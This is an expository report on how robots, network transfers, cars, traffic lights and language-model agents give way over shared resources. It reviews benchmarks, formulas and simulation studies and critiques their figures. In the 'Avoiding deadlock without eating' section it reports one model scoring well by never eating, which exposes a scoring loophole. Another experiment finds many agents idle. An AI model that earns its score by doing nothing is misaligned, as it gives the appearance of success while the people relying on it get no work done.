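If wound-wait ranks robots by urgency instead of age, the more urgent robot takes the corridor and the less urgent one waits. Deadlock is still impossible as long as there is a tie-breaker. But starvation becomes possible again, because a drinks delivery doesn't become more urgent the longer it waits.

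Urgency can also change while a robot is waiting. Suppose robot A is less urgent than robot B and is waiting for something B holds. A's patient then gets worse, and A becomes the more urgent of the two. If B asks for something A holds, each robot is waiting for the other and neither can proceed. The robots must therefore apply the rule again whenever a rank changes, which in this case would make B release what A needs.

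Chandy and Misra (1984) explain in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem* that the agent that goes first must differ from the others in some way, and that for fairness the rule must not always favour the same agent. In their method for the dining philosophers, a fork becomes dirty when somebody eats with it. Philosophers must clean a dirty fork and hand it over when asked, but may keep a clean one until they have eaten with it. Whoever has just eaten therefore gives way to a neighbour who hasn't.

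Real differences in urgency meet the first half of that requirement. Agents with unequal needs should be able to avoid deadlock more easily than identical philosophers can, provided they know the true ranking. They lose this advantage if every agent claims the top rank, because they are then identical again.

### Robots that push each other along

Priority inheritance, which stopped the resets on Pathfinder, also works for robots in a crowded building. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) divides the floor into cells and time into steps.

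1. Every robot that hasn't reached its destination gains one point of priority. A robot that has arrived drops back to almost zero. Small fixed fractions break ties.
2. The robot with the highest priority reserves the neighbouring cell nearest its destination.
3. If another robot is standing there and hasn't yet chosen a move, it inherits the first robot's priority and has to choose immediately. It can't take a reserved cell or swap places with the robot that is pushing it, but it may push a third robot.
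4. A robot with nowhere to go reports failure and stays put. The robot that pushed it then tries its next-best cell, and reports failure in turn if no cell works. This is the backtracking.
5. Robots without a move choose in order of priority until everyone has a cell, and then all of them move together.

In the paper's example, robot 7 pushes 6, which pushes 5, which pushes 4, which pushes 3. Robot 3 is boxed in, so it reports failure, and so does robot 4. Robot 5 then pushes robot 1 instead, and robot 1 pushes robot 2 out of the way, so robots 7, 6, 5 and 1 can advance.

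The method comes with a guarantee for maps on which every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop. There, the robot with the highest priority always gets the cell it wants. If $D$ is the greatest distance between any two cells, that robot arrives within $D$ steps. It then drops to the bottom and another takes the lead, so all $n$ robots reach their destinations at least once within

$$D \times n$$

steps. For 100 robots and a distance of 50, the limit is 5,000 steps, though the usual time should be much shorter. The calculation is also fast. An ordinary laptop planned routes for 1,000 agents on a map of 43,151 cells in at most five seconds, and the average cost was less than 1.5 times the ideal.

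The guarantee doesn't hold for a lift, which has only one way out. Suppose a drinks robot is inside and a medicine robot outside wants to enter. The medicine robot pushes the drinks robot, which can't swap places with it and reports failure. The medicine robot then stays where it is, because every other cell it could move to is farther from the lift. The same thing happens at the next step. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) explains that waiting doesn't help, because both robots gain priority at the same rate, so their order never changes. The paper's remedy is to give robots temporary priorities. Changi's telepresence robot avoids the problem more simply, by pausing in the lobby until the other robot has come out.

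The guarantee also doesn't mean that all robots will be at their destinations at the same time, and Okumura and colleagues saw cases of *livelock*, in which agents keep moving without making progress. The method assumes that a robot can leave its cell as soon as another pushes it. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a robot that has to turn first will still be in its cell a step later.

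The main difficulty in yielding to urgent claims is that priority measures waiting time, so a medicine robot that has just set out starts at the bottom. A designer could rank emergency robots permanently on top, and the proof then implies that a single emergency robot never has to stop on a map of loops. But routine robots would lose their guarantee, which depends on each of them eventually reaching the top. Okumura and colleagues already use tiers in their delivery version, where robots with a task outrank those without one.

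Their paper presents the method as one central program but explains how robots could run it themselves. Each robot would negotiate directly only with robots within two moves of it, and indirectly, through them, with their neighbours. Every robot must still move when another pushes it and report its priority honestly. If one firm's robots ignored the pushes, they would become moving obstacles for the others.

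### Downloads that slow down for other traffic

LEDBAT (Low Extra Delay Background Transport) is a method for sending data that can wait, such as backups and software updates, over an internet connection that other people are using. Unlike robots that push each other, which have to exchange messages, it needs no messages from the traffic it gives way to. The Internet Engineering Task Force published LEDBAT in 2012 as an experimental specification, RFC 6817. BitTorrent has used it for file sharing and Apple for software updates.

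In LEDBAT, the sender uses delay to infer how busy the connection is. When more data arrives at a router than it can pass on, the surplus waits in a queue and every packet takes longer.

1. The sender marks each packet with the time, and the receiver reports how long it took to arrive.
2. The sender treats the shortest recent delay as the delay of an empty connection.
3. It subtracts that from the current delay to estimate the time $d$ that packets spend in queues.
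4. It compares $d$ with a target $T$ of at most 100 milliseconds, and adjusts how much data it keeps in transit.

For each round trip, the amount in transit changes by up to

$$\frac{T-d}{T}$$

packets. Suppose packets take 20 milliseconds on an empty connection and the target is 100. A backup running alone speeds up until the delay reaches 120. If somebody then starts an ordinary download and the delay rises to 170, $d$ is 150 and the backup sheds half a packet per round trip. It keeps slowing down while the queue stays long, and speeds up again when the other traffic stops. If a packet gets lost, the sender halves the amount in transit.

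A LEDBAT transfer is designed to add little more than the target delay when it runs alone, and never to speed up faster than an ordinary transfer. These limits don't guarantee that it will always yield. If a router's queue can hold only 50 milliseconds of data, the queuing delay $d$ never reaches the 100-millisecond target, so the backup doesn't give way. It keeps speeding up until the router drops packets, much as an ordinary download does.

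LEDBAT transfers can also share a connection unfairly with each other. Suppose a second backup starts while the first is holding the delay at 120 milliseconds. The second has never measured the delay on an empty connection, so it takes 120 as its baseline and aims for 220. The first then estimates a queuing delay of 200 milliseconds, twice its target, and slows almost to a stop. The second gets nearly all the bandwidth, although neither backup is more urgent. The error lasts until the queue empties long enough for the second backup to measure the true baseline.

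The method can't distinguish urgent traffic from any other kind. A backup slows down for a video game just as it does for a medical scan, because it detects only a longer queue. This works well enough when the yielding traffic really is unimportant. It also avoids false claims, since the principal only has to declare its own traffic unimportant, and nobody gets a faster connection by doing that. Where most work can wait, asking agents to mark their own work as low priority may be easier than verifying claims of high priority.

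### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether agents built on language models, which can read a rule or discuss what to do, avoid a deadlock that computer scientists solved decades ago. It covered five models and a baseline that picked legal moves at random. In each run, five copies of the same model played the dining philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait, and anyone holding both forks ate automatically. The prompt explained deadlock and asked the philosophers to avoid it.

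| Model | Runs of each kind | Deadlock, moving simultaneously | Deadlock, moving in turn | Group meals per step, moving simultaneously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 0% | 0.30 |

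When all agents moved at once, no model deadlocked less often than random play. Sensible agents that reason alike reach for the same fork, which random agents rarely do. The samples are small, so GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%, which overlaps with the range for random play. Three models also produced more meals than the random players, so the deadlock rate alone understates their performance.

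Claude Opus 4.5 had a different problem when the philosophers moved in turn. In its failed runs, it chose to wait in about 36% of moves, compared with 11% for Gemini. No philosopher got two forks or put one down before time ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these timeouts as deadlocks, although the philosophers weren't all holding one fork each. The difference hardly matters to the people who need the resource.

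They then tried to cure Gemini, the model that failed most often when all moved at once.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
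| Advice to wait now and then before taking a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages probably fails because all the philosophers announce their plans at the same time. They learn that the plans clash but have no chance to agree on new ones. With three rounds they can revise, and Gemini's philosophers then did what they had announced in 76% of cases. Llama did no better with one round, deadlocking in 93.3% of 30 runs. Zero deadlocks in only 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, but the drop from 90% is far too large to be luck.

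For five philosophers, the best of these fixes was the fork rule, under which even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. It added only one paragraph to the instructions, whereas three rounds of messages required four to five times as many calls to the model. But the philosophers shared meals less equally under the rule than they did with messages. The rule also works only if the agents have numbers and all know it. Agents meeting for the first time at a lift door would need to get numbers from somewhere, perhaps the serial numbers on their credentials.

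Advising agents to wait now and then is a loose version of Lehmann and Rabin's coin toss. Nobody deadlocked, but the randomness left the group eating less than half as much as it did under the rule about forks.

### Avoiding deadlock without eating

In June 2026, the same two researchers tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, which covers 630 runs, 30 for each model at each table size (five, ten and fifteen philosophers). The philosophers moved one at a time, in an order that changed every round, and each run lasted five rounds. Eating was now a separate move, so a meal took at least three turns and nobody could eat more than once per run. The results for five philosophers were as follows.

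| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per run, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral-Small avoided deadlock in five of six runs, but its philosophers never ate. Its average score was 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock whether or not anybody ate. An agent that never claims anything can't cause a deadlock, so any test of yielding also has to measure how much work gets done.

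Hasan and BusiReddyGari used the same score to train Qwen3-14B, and the trained version ate less and deadlocked slightly more often. They did only one training run of 16 steps, and the differences are small, so the result is weak evidence about whether training could work.

The two studies don't show whether models are improving. From the first study to the second, Claude's deadlock rate when philosophers moved in turn fell from 60% to 10%, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 53%. But the June study counted a run as deadlocked only if every philosopher held one fork and waited for the other, so it would not have counted the long standoffs that accounted for Claude's earlier failures. Neither study tested Claude Opus 5 or the GPT-6 models, which have appeared since.

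Larger tables seem to help in both. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.45 with five philosophers to 0.97 with fifteen. Under the scoring formula, a score of 0.97 means it deadlocked in fewer than about one run in seven. A deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with more philosophers. But a few members of a large group may still never eat, so this result doesn't show that adding robots to a hospital makes yielding safer.

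### When some claims matter more

The philosophers in both studies had equal claims because none was hungrier than its neighbours. The tests therefore measured whether agents could take turns, not whether they would give way to a greater need.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a group of agents with nobody in charge. Each agent worked for a different user, and all of them shared one key to an online service with a limited budget. The users' jobs differed in importance, but each agent initially knew only its own job's deadline and the consequences of missing it. The agents had to message each other to find out whose job mattered most.

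Many agents did nothing. As the group grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Some may have been right to hold back, since a limited budget can't serve everybody. The number of active GPT-5.6-sol agents rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 4. But the number of active Sonnet 5 agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6, even though there were four times as many jobs to choose from. That looks more like agents all waiting for one another than like a group giving way to its most urgent member.

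In other experiments with unequal urgency, a central scheduler or planner makes the decisions. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with private deadlines compete for a single machine. Each explains where it thinks it should rank and how long a slot it needs, then bids credits from a fixed starting budget, and a scheduler assigns the slots. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026), each agent has its own cost per step, which it may misreport, and a central planner chooses all the routes.

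A version of the dining philosophers with unequal hunger would be easy to build. One philosopher could lose 20 points for every step without food while the others lose 1, and only that philosopher would know about it. Researchers would measure how long the hungriest philosopher waits, along with deadlocks and total meals. A second version could let the others pretend to be just as hungry.

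## Training agents to give way

The rule about forks prevented deadlock because someone worked out the right behaviour in advance. A trained agent instead learns whatever behaviour scores best on a numerical objective. If that objective counts only the agent's own delay and safety, the agent will give way only when doing so reduces its delay or makes it safer. A designer who wants it to yield to another agent's greater need has to include other agents' losses in the objective.

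### The courtesy formula

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, introduced a way to do this for driverless cars. Planning software had begun to predict how human drivers would react to the car, and cars that could count on a human to brake were cutting people off and inching into junctions to go first. The proposed remedy was to have the car minimise

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

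Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. $C_H$ is the human driver's cost if the car carries out its plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is that driver's cost in an alternative situation used as the baseline. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference between $C_H$ and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ counts in the car's planning.

Because the formula subtracts a baseline, the car isn't penalized for harm it didn't cause, such as the delay of a driver already stuck in a jam. It also gets no credit for leaving a driver better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

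In the lift example, the drinks robot loses nothing by going first and 2 units by yielding, but going first causes a loss of 200 units for the medicine delivery. If the baseline is an empty lift, the drinks robot yields when $200\lambda > 2$, so a weight of just over 0.01 is enough. But the robot has to know about the 200 units. The formula assumes that the car knows the other driver's cost function, which a claimant usually keeps private.

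In simulation, a car with a larger weight left a bigger gap when it merged in front of a human driver, and merged behind if the human was going fast enough. When turning left across a human's path, it waited in the middle of the junction, whereas a selfish car turned immediately and made the human brake.

### How the baseline decides who goes first

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines. The choice made no difference in most of their scenarios, but it mattered when a human driver wanted to turn right while the driverless car came straight on from the left.

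| Baseline | What the human would have done | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | Turned immediately | The human |
| The car does everything it can to help | Turned immediately, because the car slowed down | The human |
| The car carries on as before | Slowed down and waited | The car |

Under the last baseline, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the car adds no inconvenience by going first. Raising $\lambda$ has no effect because it multiplies zero. Similarly, if the drinks robot is already rolling into the lift, this baseline counts the medicine's loss of 200 units as normal, so no value of $\lambda$ will make the robot stop.

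The baseline therefore works like a right of way. "Carrying on as before" protects whoever is already moving, which is reasonable in ordinary traffic, where the car may have a passenger with needs too. The law on ambulances is closer to the first baseline, since drivers must leave the road almost as clear as if they weren't there.

Under the helpful baseline, a car may have to do more than get out of the way. In one scenario, an obstacle blocked the driverless car's lane, a human was approaching in the other lane, and a third car was waiting behind. With a high enough weight, the driverless car backed up to keep the third car out of the human's way. The third car's delay didn't count because the formula covered only one person. Sun and colleagues doubt that this is practical on real roads but suggest it for settings where humans have priority over machines.

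They also acknowledge that the weight is hard to set. One option is to estimate it from human behaviour. They estimated the cost function from 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested it on another 53. Adding the courtesy term brought the predicted paths closer to the real ones. But a weight estimated this way reflects how considerate people are when they change lanes, and a car may need a far higher one for an ambulance.

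### Cars that share each other's rewards

Later researchers applied the idea to groups of cars through *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several agents together by trial and error, each guided by a numerical reward. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, gave each driverless car the reward

$$R = r_{\text{own}} \cos\phi + r_{\text{others}} \sin\phi.$$

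At an angle $\phi$ of 0° the car counts only its own reward, at 45° it weighs others' rewards equally with its own, and at 90° it counts only others' rewards. The ratio of the two weights, $\tan\phi$, corresponds to $\lambda$. Traffic modellers had used a similar weight since at least 2007, in a lane-changing model with a "politeness factor". Toghi and colleagues use that model to simulate the human drivers.

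In their test, a vehicle on a ramp has to merge into a stream of human-driven cars and four driverless ones. No vehicle can stop, so one that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the ramp. Training is difficult because each car has to adapt to others that are also changing. The researchers therefore trained one car at a time for a few steps while the behaviour of the rest stayed fixed. They then copied the result to all of them before training the next car.

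Most human drivers failed to merge when the driverless cars were selfish or took only each other into account. A driverless merging vehicle took more risks, but more than a third of its attempts still failed among selfish cars. Merging succeeded much more often when the cars took everyone into account, but only if all four did so.

| Driverless cars that care about everyone | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
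|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In a typical successful run, one car slowed down and then changed lanes to open a gap, while the others sped up to make room. Because the researchers designed the scenario so that no car could make room alone, the table shows that such situations are possible but not how common they are. In these situations, a company that trains its cars to give way may see little benefit until its competitors do the same.

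Toghi and colleagues also trained cars at many angles. Crashes and failed merges were both least common at angles between selfish and selfless. One reason is probably that a car that gives no weight to its own progress drives badly and holds up the traffic behind it.

This is weaker evidence for general altruism than it seems. The cars received a bonus when the merge succeeded, and the bonus affected training about ten times as much as the rest of the reward. A selfish car never received it, because it was in the part of the reward that $\sin\phi$ multiplies. The experiment therefore shows mainly that cars can learn to cooperate on an event that the designer has singled out. Apart from the bonus, the reward measured other drivers' interests by quantities such as their speed, with nearby drivers counting for more. It did not take into account how urgent a driver's trip was.

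### Clearing a lane for an ambulance

Ambulances are an easier case because the designer knows in advance whose interests should count most. In the doctoral thesis *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas*, Su (2025) trained driverless cars to clear a lane through mixed traffic. This cut the emergency vehicle's simulated travel time by up to 40%, and the reduction was larger when more of the cars were driverless.

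*Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning* (Su, January 2026) developed the idea on a straight, two-lane road 200 metres long. Some of the cars were "connected", meaning they exchanged radio messages and followed the trained controller. Simulated humans drove the rest.

The controller has two levels. Every 2.5 seconds, a planner reads the position and speed of every vehicle and gives each connected car one of four instructions: yield hard, yield normally, hold position or speed up. Every half second, a program in each connected car turns the instruction into acceleration and sideways movement, using only data about vehicles within 30 metres. Both levels represent the traffic as a network of neighbouring vehicles, so they can handle different numbers of cars without retraining.

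All the connected cars receive the same reward at each half-second step.

| What the reward measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| The ambulance's speed, as a share of 12 metres per second | 5 |
| How clear the lane ahead of the ambulance is | 2 |
| Collisions, at minus 10 points each | 1 |
| The connected cars' average speed, as a share of 4.5 metres per second | 0.5 |
| Smooth driving | 0.2 |

Under these weights, slowing the ambulance by 1 metre per second loses 5/12, or 0.42 points, while lowering the connected cars' average speed by the same amount loses 0.5/4.5, or 0.11 points. The ambulance therefore counts almost four times as much as all the connected cars together. Because the reward uses the cars' average speed, this ratio stays the same however many there are. The reward doesn't directly count delays to human-driven cars.

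The weight on collisions looks low, because a collision loses only the 10 points that an ambulance at full speed earns in one second. When Su raised this weight, the share of runs with a collision fell from 0.3% to 0.1% and the ambulance took one second longer, which seems a good trade.

Training took 10,000 simulated runs, starting with the easiest traffic. The first runs had six to nine vehicles, most of them connected, and the last had 12 to 18, with at most a third connected. During training only, an extra program used the whole scene to estimate how well things were going. A car that pulled over received the same reward as one that did nothing, so this estimate helped to identify which actions had improved the shared reward.

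Su reports that the ambulance took 15.8 seconds on average, 44.6% less than in uncoordinated traffic (28.5 seconds) and 28.3% less than with an earlier learning method (22.1 seconds). Connected cars kept to 81% of their normal speed, compared with 82% without coordination. They had learned to start moving right in groups of three or four, three to five seconds before the ambulance arrived.

The system still helped when few cars were connected.

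| Connected cars | Ambulance's time over 200 metres |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 seconds |
| 33% | 18.2 seconds |
| 67% | 14.9 seconds |
| 100% | 14.2 seconds |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the first third of the cars. In traffic denser than any in training, with 20 to 25 vehicles, the average time rose from 15.8 to 18.7 seconds, while the earlier method's rose from 22.1 to 31.2 seconds.

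However, these times can't all be right as described. At the ambulance's stated top speed of 12 metres per second, 200 metres takes 16.7 seconds. Even an empty road would therefore cut the uncoordinated time by only 41.5%, less than the reported 44.6%. Either the ambulance went faster than stated or the timing didn't cover the whole road. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

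The comparison with uncoordinated traffic also favours the trained system. The simulated human drivers follow a standard car-following model, and the study describes no reaction to a siren. Real drivers usually pull over, if imperfectly, so a trained system would improve on them less. The simulated traffic is also implausibly dangerous. Without coordination, 2.3% of runs included a collision. If that rate held on every 200 metres of a 4-kilometre trip, more than a third of ambulance journeys would involve one.

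### Traffic lights that learn

*EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) trained traffic lights instead of cars and chose the ambulance's route at the same time. The lights and the route affect each other because turning lights green changes the traffic, which can change the fastest route.

For the route, each junction $i$ stores an estimate of the ambulance's remaining time to its destination. It keeps updating this from its neighbours' estimates:

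$$\text{ETA}_i = \min_j \left(\text{ETA}_j + T_{ij}\right),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the current travel time to neighbour $j$. The junction then directs the ambulance to whichever neighbour gives the smallest total. No computer needs to recalculate the whole route.

The reward for each junction's traffic lights depends on where the ambulance is. The junction the ambulance is approaching loses one point every five seconds until the ambulance has passed. The next junction on the route earns half its reward for keeping traffic flowing evenly and half for emptying the street that the ambulance is about to enter. All other junctions manage only ordinary traffic. During training, each junction's reward also includes the rewards of other junctions, which count for less the farther away they are.

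EMVLight cut the ambulance's travel time by at most 42.6%. On a plain grid of 25 junctions, the ambulance was 16% faster on average than with other methods that also updated the route during the trip. In a simulated part of Manhattan, it took 293 seconds with EMVLight, compared with 501 with the best competing method.

Other traffic also moved faster. The average Manhattan trip took 782 seconds, compared with 855 under the best alternative. Under ordinary fixed-time lights, the average was 1,650 seconds even without an ambulance, so the existing timing left much room for improvement. Lights that learn to manage traffic better can therefore help an ambulance and everyone else at once, but in a city where the lights were already well timed, helping the ambulance would delay other traffic more.

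EMVLight assumes the cooperation that the January 2026 study tries to teach. In EMVLight, drivers open a lane whenever there is enough space to pull over. Suppose a two-lane street holds 20 vehicles, with room for 4 more on the shoulder. Clearing one lane leaves 10 places in the other lane and 4 on the shoulder, so the ambulance drives at full speed if there are at most 14 vehicles. With 15 or more, it moves no faster than the traffic.

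### A dial for urgency

Training traffic lights by trial and error on real streets would be dangerous, because the lights would make mistakes while ambulances were using them. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, March 2026) avoided this by training a model on recorded data. Each recording listed, step by step, the state of the traffic, the setting of the lights and the total reward still to come. The model learned to predict the setting of the lights from the state of the traffic and the reward still to come.

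A dispatcher can then enter a target for the total reward, and the model chooses the settings that went with similar totals in the recordings. Since most of the reward comes from the ambulance's progress, a higher target gets the ambulance to its destination faster. The following results are for a grid of 16 junctions.

| Target | Ambulance's trip | Average delay to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
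| 100 | 72.4 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| 0 | 88.6 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| −100 | 108.7 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| −400 | 138.2 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

At a target of 0, the trained system took less time and delayed other vehicles less than a fixed preemption plan, which took 142.3 seconds and delayed them by 12.4. The reported times are plausible, even though the study gives 120 seconds as the minimum for an average trip with every light green, which would make 88.6 impossible. That minimum assumes six blocks, the longest direct route on this grid, but the study's rule for choosing trips gives an average of about three blocks, or 62 seconds.

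The dial partly solves the problem of setting the weight, because someone who knows about the patient can set it for each trip. Moving it from 0 to 100 saves the ambulance 16 seconds and delays each of more than 1,600 other vehicles by an extra 5.5 seconds, or about two and a half hours in total. Most people would probably accept that for a cardiac arrest, where each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10%, but it would be absurd for a routine transfer.

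A dispatcher can also set the target too high. At a target of 150, higher than anything in the recordings, the lights behaved erratically in 8% of runs. With three times as many vehicles as in training, the lights also sometimes pushed cars into streets that were already full, and the resulting jam delayed the ambulance more than a cautious setting would have. The ambulance's trip in this heavy traffic still averaged 134.7 seconds, compared with 215.2 under the fixed plan.

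The average delay also doesn't show who waits longest. At a target of 0, vehicles along the ambulance's route waited 8 to 10 seconds, and those on nearby cross streets waited 14 to 16. If ambulances keep using the same roads to a hospital, the same neighbours lose time on every trip. In a test they describe as preliminary, Su and colleagues added a second setting to limit the total disruption. Oddly, the strictest limit produced less delay for other traffic than the loosest and also faster ambulance trips on the whole, so a dispatcher would have no reason to relax it.

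The recordings came from a simulator, and real ones might not work as well. In 70% of the recorded runs, a simple rule turned every light green for the ambulance. The rest used random settings or the same rule with random mistakes. When the researchers trained the model only on runs that used the simple rule without mistakes, the ambulance's trip lengthened from 88.6 to 118.5 seconds, because the model had too few bad examples to learn to tell a high total from a low one. A city's own records would probably also have too few bad examples, since cities don't change their lights at random when an ambulance is on the way.

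### What training left out

Haoran Su is an author of all four of these works on emergency vehicles, and of the earlier learning method that the January study improves on. The works therefore do not independently confirm each other, and all their results come from simulations.

In the January study, every connected car also receives the same reward, so a car loses nothing by pulling over if the ambulance speeds up enough. On a real street, the cars would belong to different companies, each with its own passengers to deliver. A company that trained its cars on their own travel time would get cars that leave it to other cars to pull over. The study therefore shows that cars can learn the manoeuvre when they share a reward, but not that their owners would want them to.

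Every ambulance in the simulation is also on a genuine emergency call. The controller receives a yes-or-no signal that marks the emergency vehicle, along with its exact position, over a radio link that never fails. It doesn't have to recognize flashing lights, which real driverless cars have failed to do. Because the signal is never false in training, the cars have no incentive to learn when to disregard it.

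To teach agents when to give way, a designer would have to include false and trivial claims in training, provide some evidence that distinguishes them from real ones, and penalise needless yielding. The proportions would matter, because if 99% of the training claims were real, an agent could score well by yielding to every claim.

None of the experiments includes two emergencies at once. Su raises the case of two ambulances approaching a junction from different directions, and asks whether a cardiac arrest should go ahead of a fire that threatens only property. The simplest extension, adding the second vehicle's speed to the shared reward, would lead the cars to help whichever vehicle was easier to speed up. If the fire engine had three cars in its way and the ambulance had ten, the fire engine would probably go first. To prevent that, the designer would have to give the cars each vehicle's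 urgency and weight its speed by that urgency in the reward, which requires somebody to rank the two emergencies before training starts.

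## How yielding agents are exploited, and what protects them

If a car learns to always give way, other agents can notice the habit and exploit it by pushing ahead, without having to lie.

### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road, and whoever swerves loses time. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) uses $b$ for the value of a clear run and $c$ for the loss from swerving. If $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 4, a driver's payoffs are as follows.

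| The driver's choice | If the other goes straight | If the other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 (they crash) | 10 |
| Swerve | 6 | 6 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability $q$, going straight earns $b(1-q)$ on average and swerving earns $b-c$. Going straight is therefore better when

$$q < \frac{c}{b},$$

which is 40% here. Against a driver who always swerves, $q$ is zero, and going straight earns 4 more every time.

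If the same driver always swerves, the pair as a whole loses nothing, because one of them has to swerve and the payoffs add up to 16 either way. The pair does lose when needs differ. Suppose robots A and B meet in a narrow corridor every day, and each is in a hurry half the time, independently of the other. Waiting loses a robot 20 units if it is in a hurry and 2 if it isn't. If the less hurried robot always waits, the average loss is 6.5 units. If A always waits, the average loss is 11, the same as if a coin toss decided who waits. A's yielding was meant to let the more urgent robot go first, but B always goes first, regardless of urgency.

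### Pedestrians and driverless cars

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats crossing the street as a game of chicken. Pedestrians today usually wait for cars even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, who may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car has no drunk or distracted driver, and it obeys the law. As long as it has room to brake, a pedestrian can safely step in front of it and a cyclist can take up the whole lane. The surest way to win at chicken is to prefer a crash to swerving, and no responsible company would build a car that did so.

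Millard-Ball expects cars to do this to each other too, cutting in because the car behind will brake. Driverless cars could become slow in dense city centres, and this may hold back their adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time. Planners could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or they could accept the change and give more streets to pedestrians.

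The argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that they may not be able to while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road. In that case $q$ is an average over all the cars that look alike, so the presence of careless human drivers protects the cautious self-driving cars.

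Surveys give the argument some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers, and thought it less dangerous. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, who watched videos of approaching cars, those who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross. But respondents in both surveys were in no danger of being hit, so their answers may not match what they would do on a real road.

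People were much more careful in the simulated crossings of *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024). When the car yielded, more than 90% of participants who crossed in front of it waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. When it didn't yield, 92% let it pass first. Participants rarely started to cross while the car was still far away and had given no sign of its intentions (118 of 3,000 trials). However, slightly more people crossed in front of a car that wasn't going to yield when it displayed a flashing icon marking it as automated.

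These results are evidence against routine exploitation, but they don't test the case Millard-Ball describes, in which people are supposed to push ahead because they are certain the car will stop. Some of the simulated cars drove on, so participants had good reason to wait. In 71% of the studies that *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) covers, the car could likewise either yield or continue. The review warns that participants who expect a car always to stop may step straight into the road. Including cars that drive on avoids that problem, but it also removes the certainty that Millard-Ball's case requires.

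In interviews, residents of US cities where driverless cars operate most often described road users who were more cautious around the cars, let them pass, or waved and gawked. They also described some who cut the cars off, slowed them down or crossed recklessly in front of them. Interviews can't show how often this happens per mile, or whether human drivers get the same treatment.

Laboratory games suggest that people feel freer to exploit a machine than a person. LMU Munich's account, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, describes nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, who expected artificial partners to be as cooperative as human ones but betrayed them much more often to earn more money.

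### When the car swerves by itself

Shirado and colleagues tested what happens when drivers know that a machine will prevent a crash. They had 150 pairs of people drive small robotic cars over the internet, starting from opposite ends of one road. A car that left the road lost 75% of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds together, and each driver could earn up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly.

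Some cars only gave a warning. Others also stopped once by themselves, swerved at the last moment, or did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
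| Automatic swerving | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
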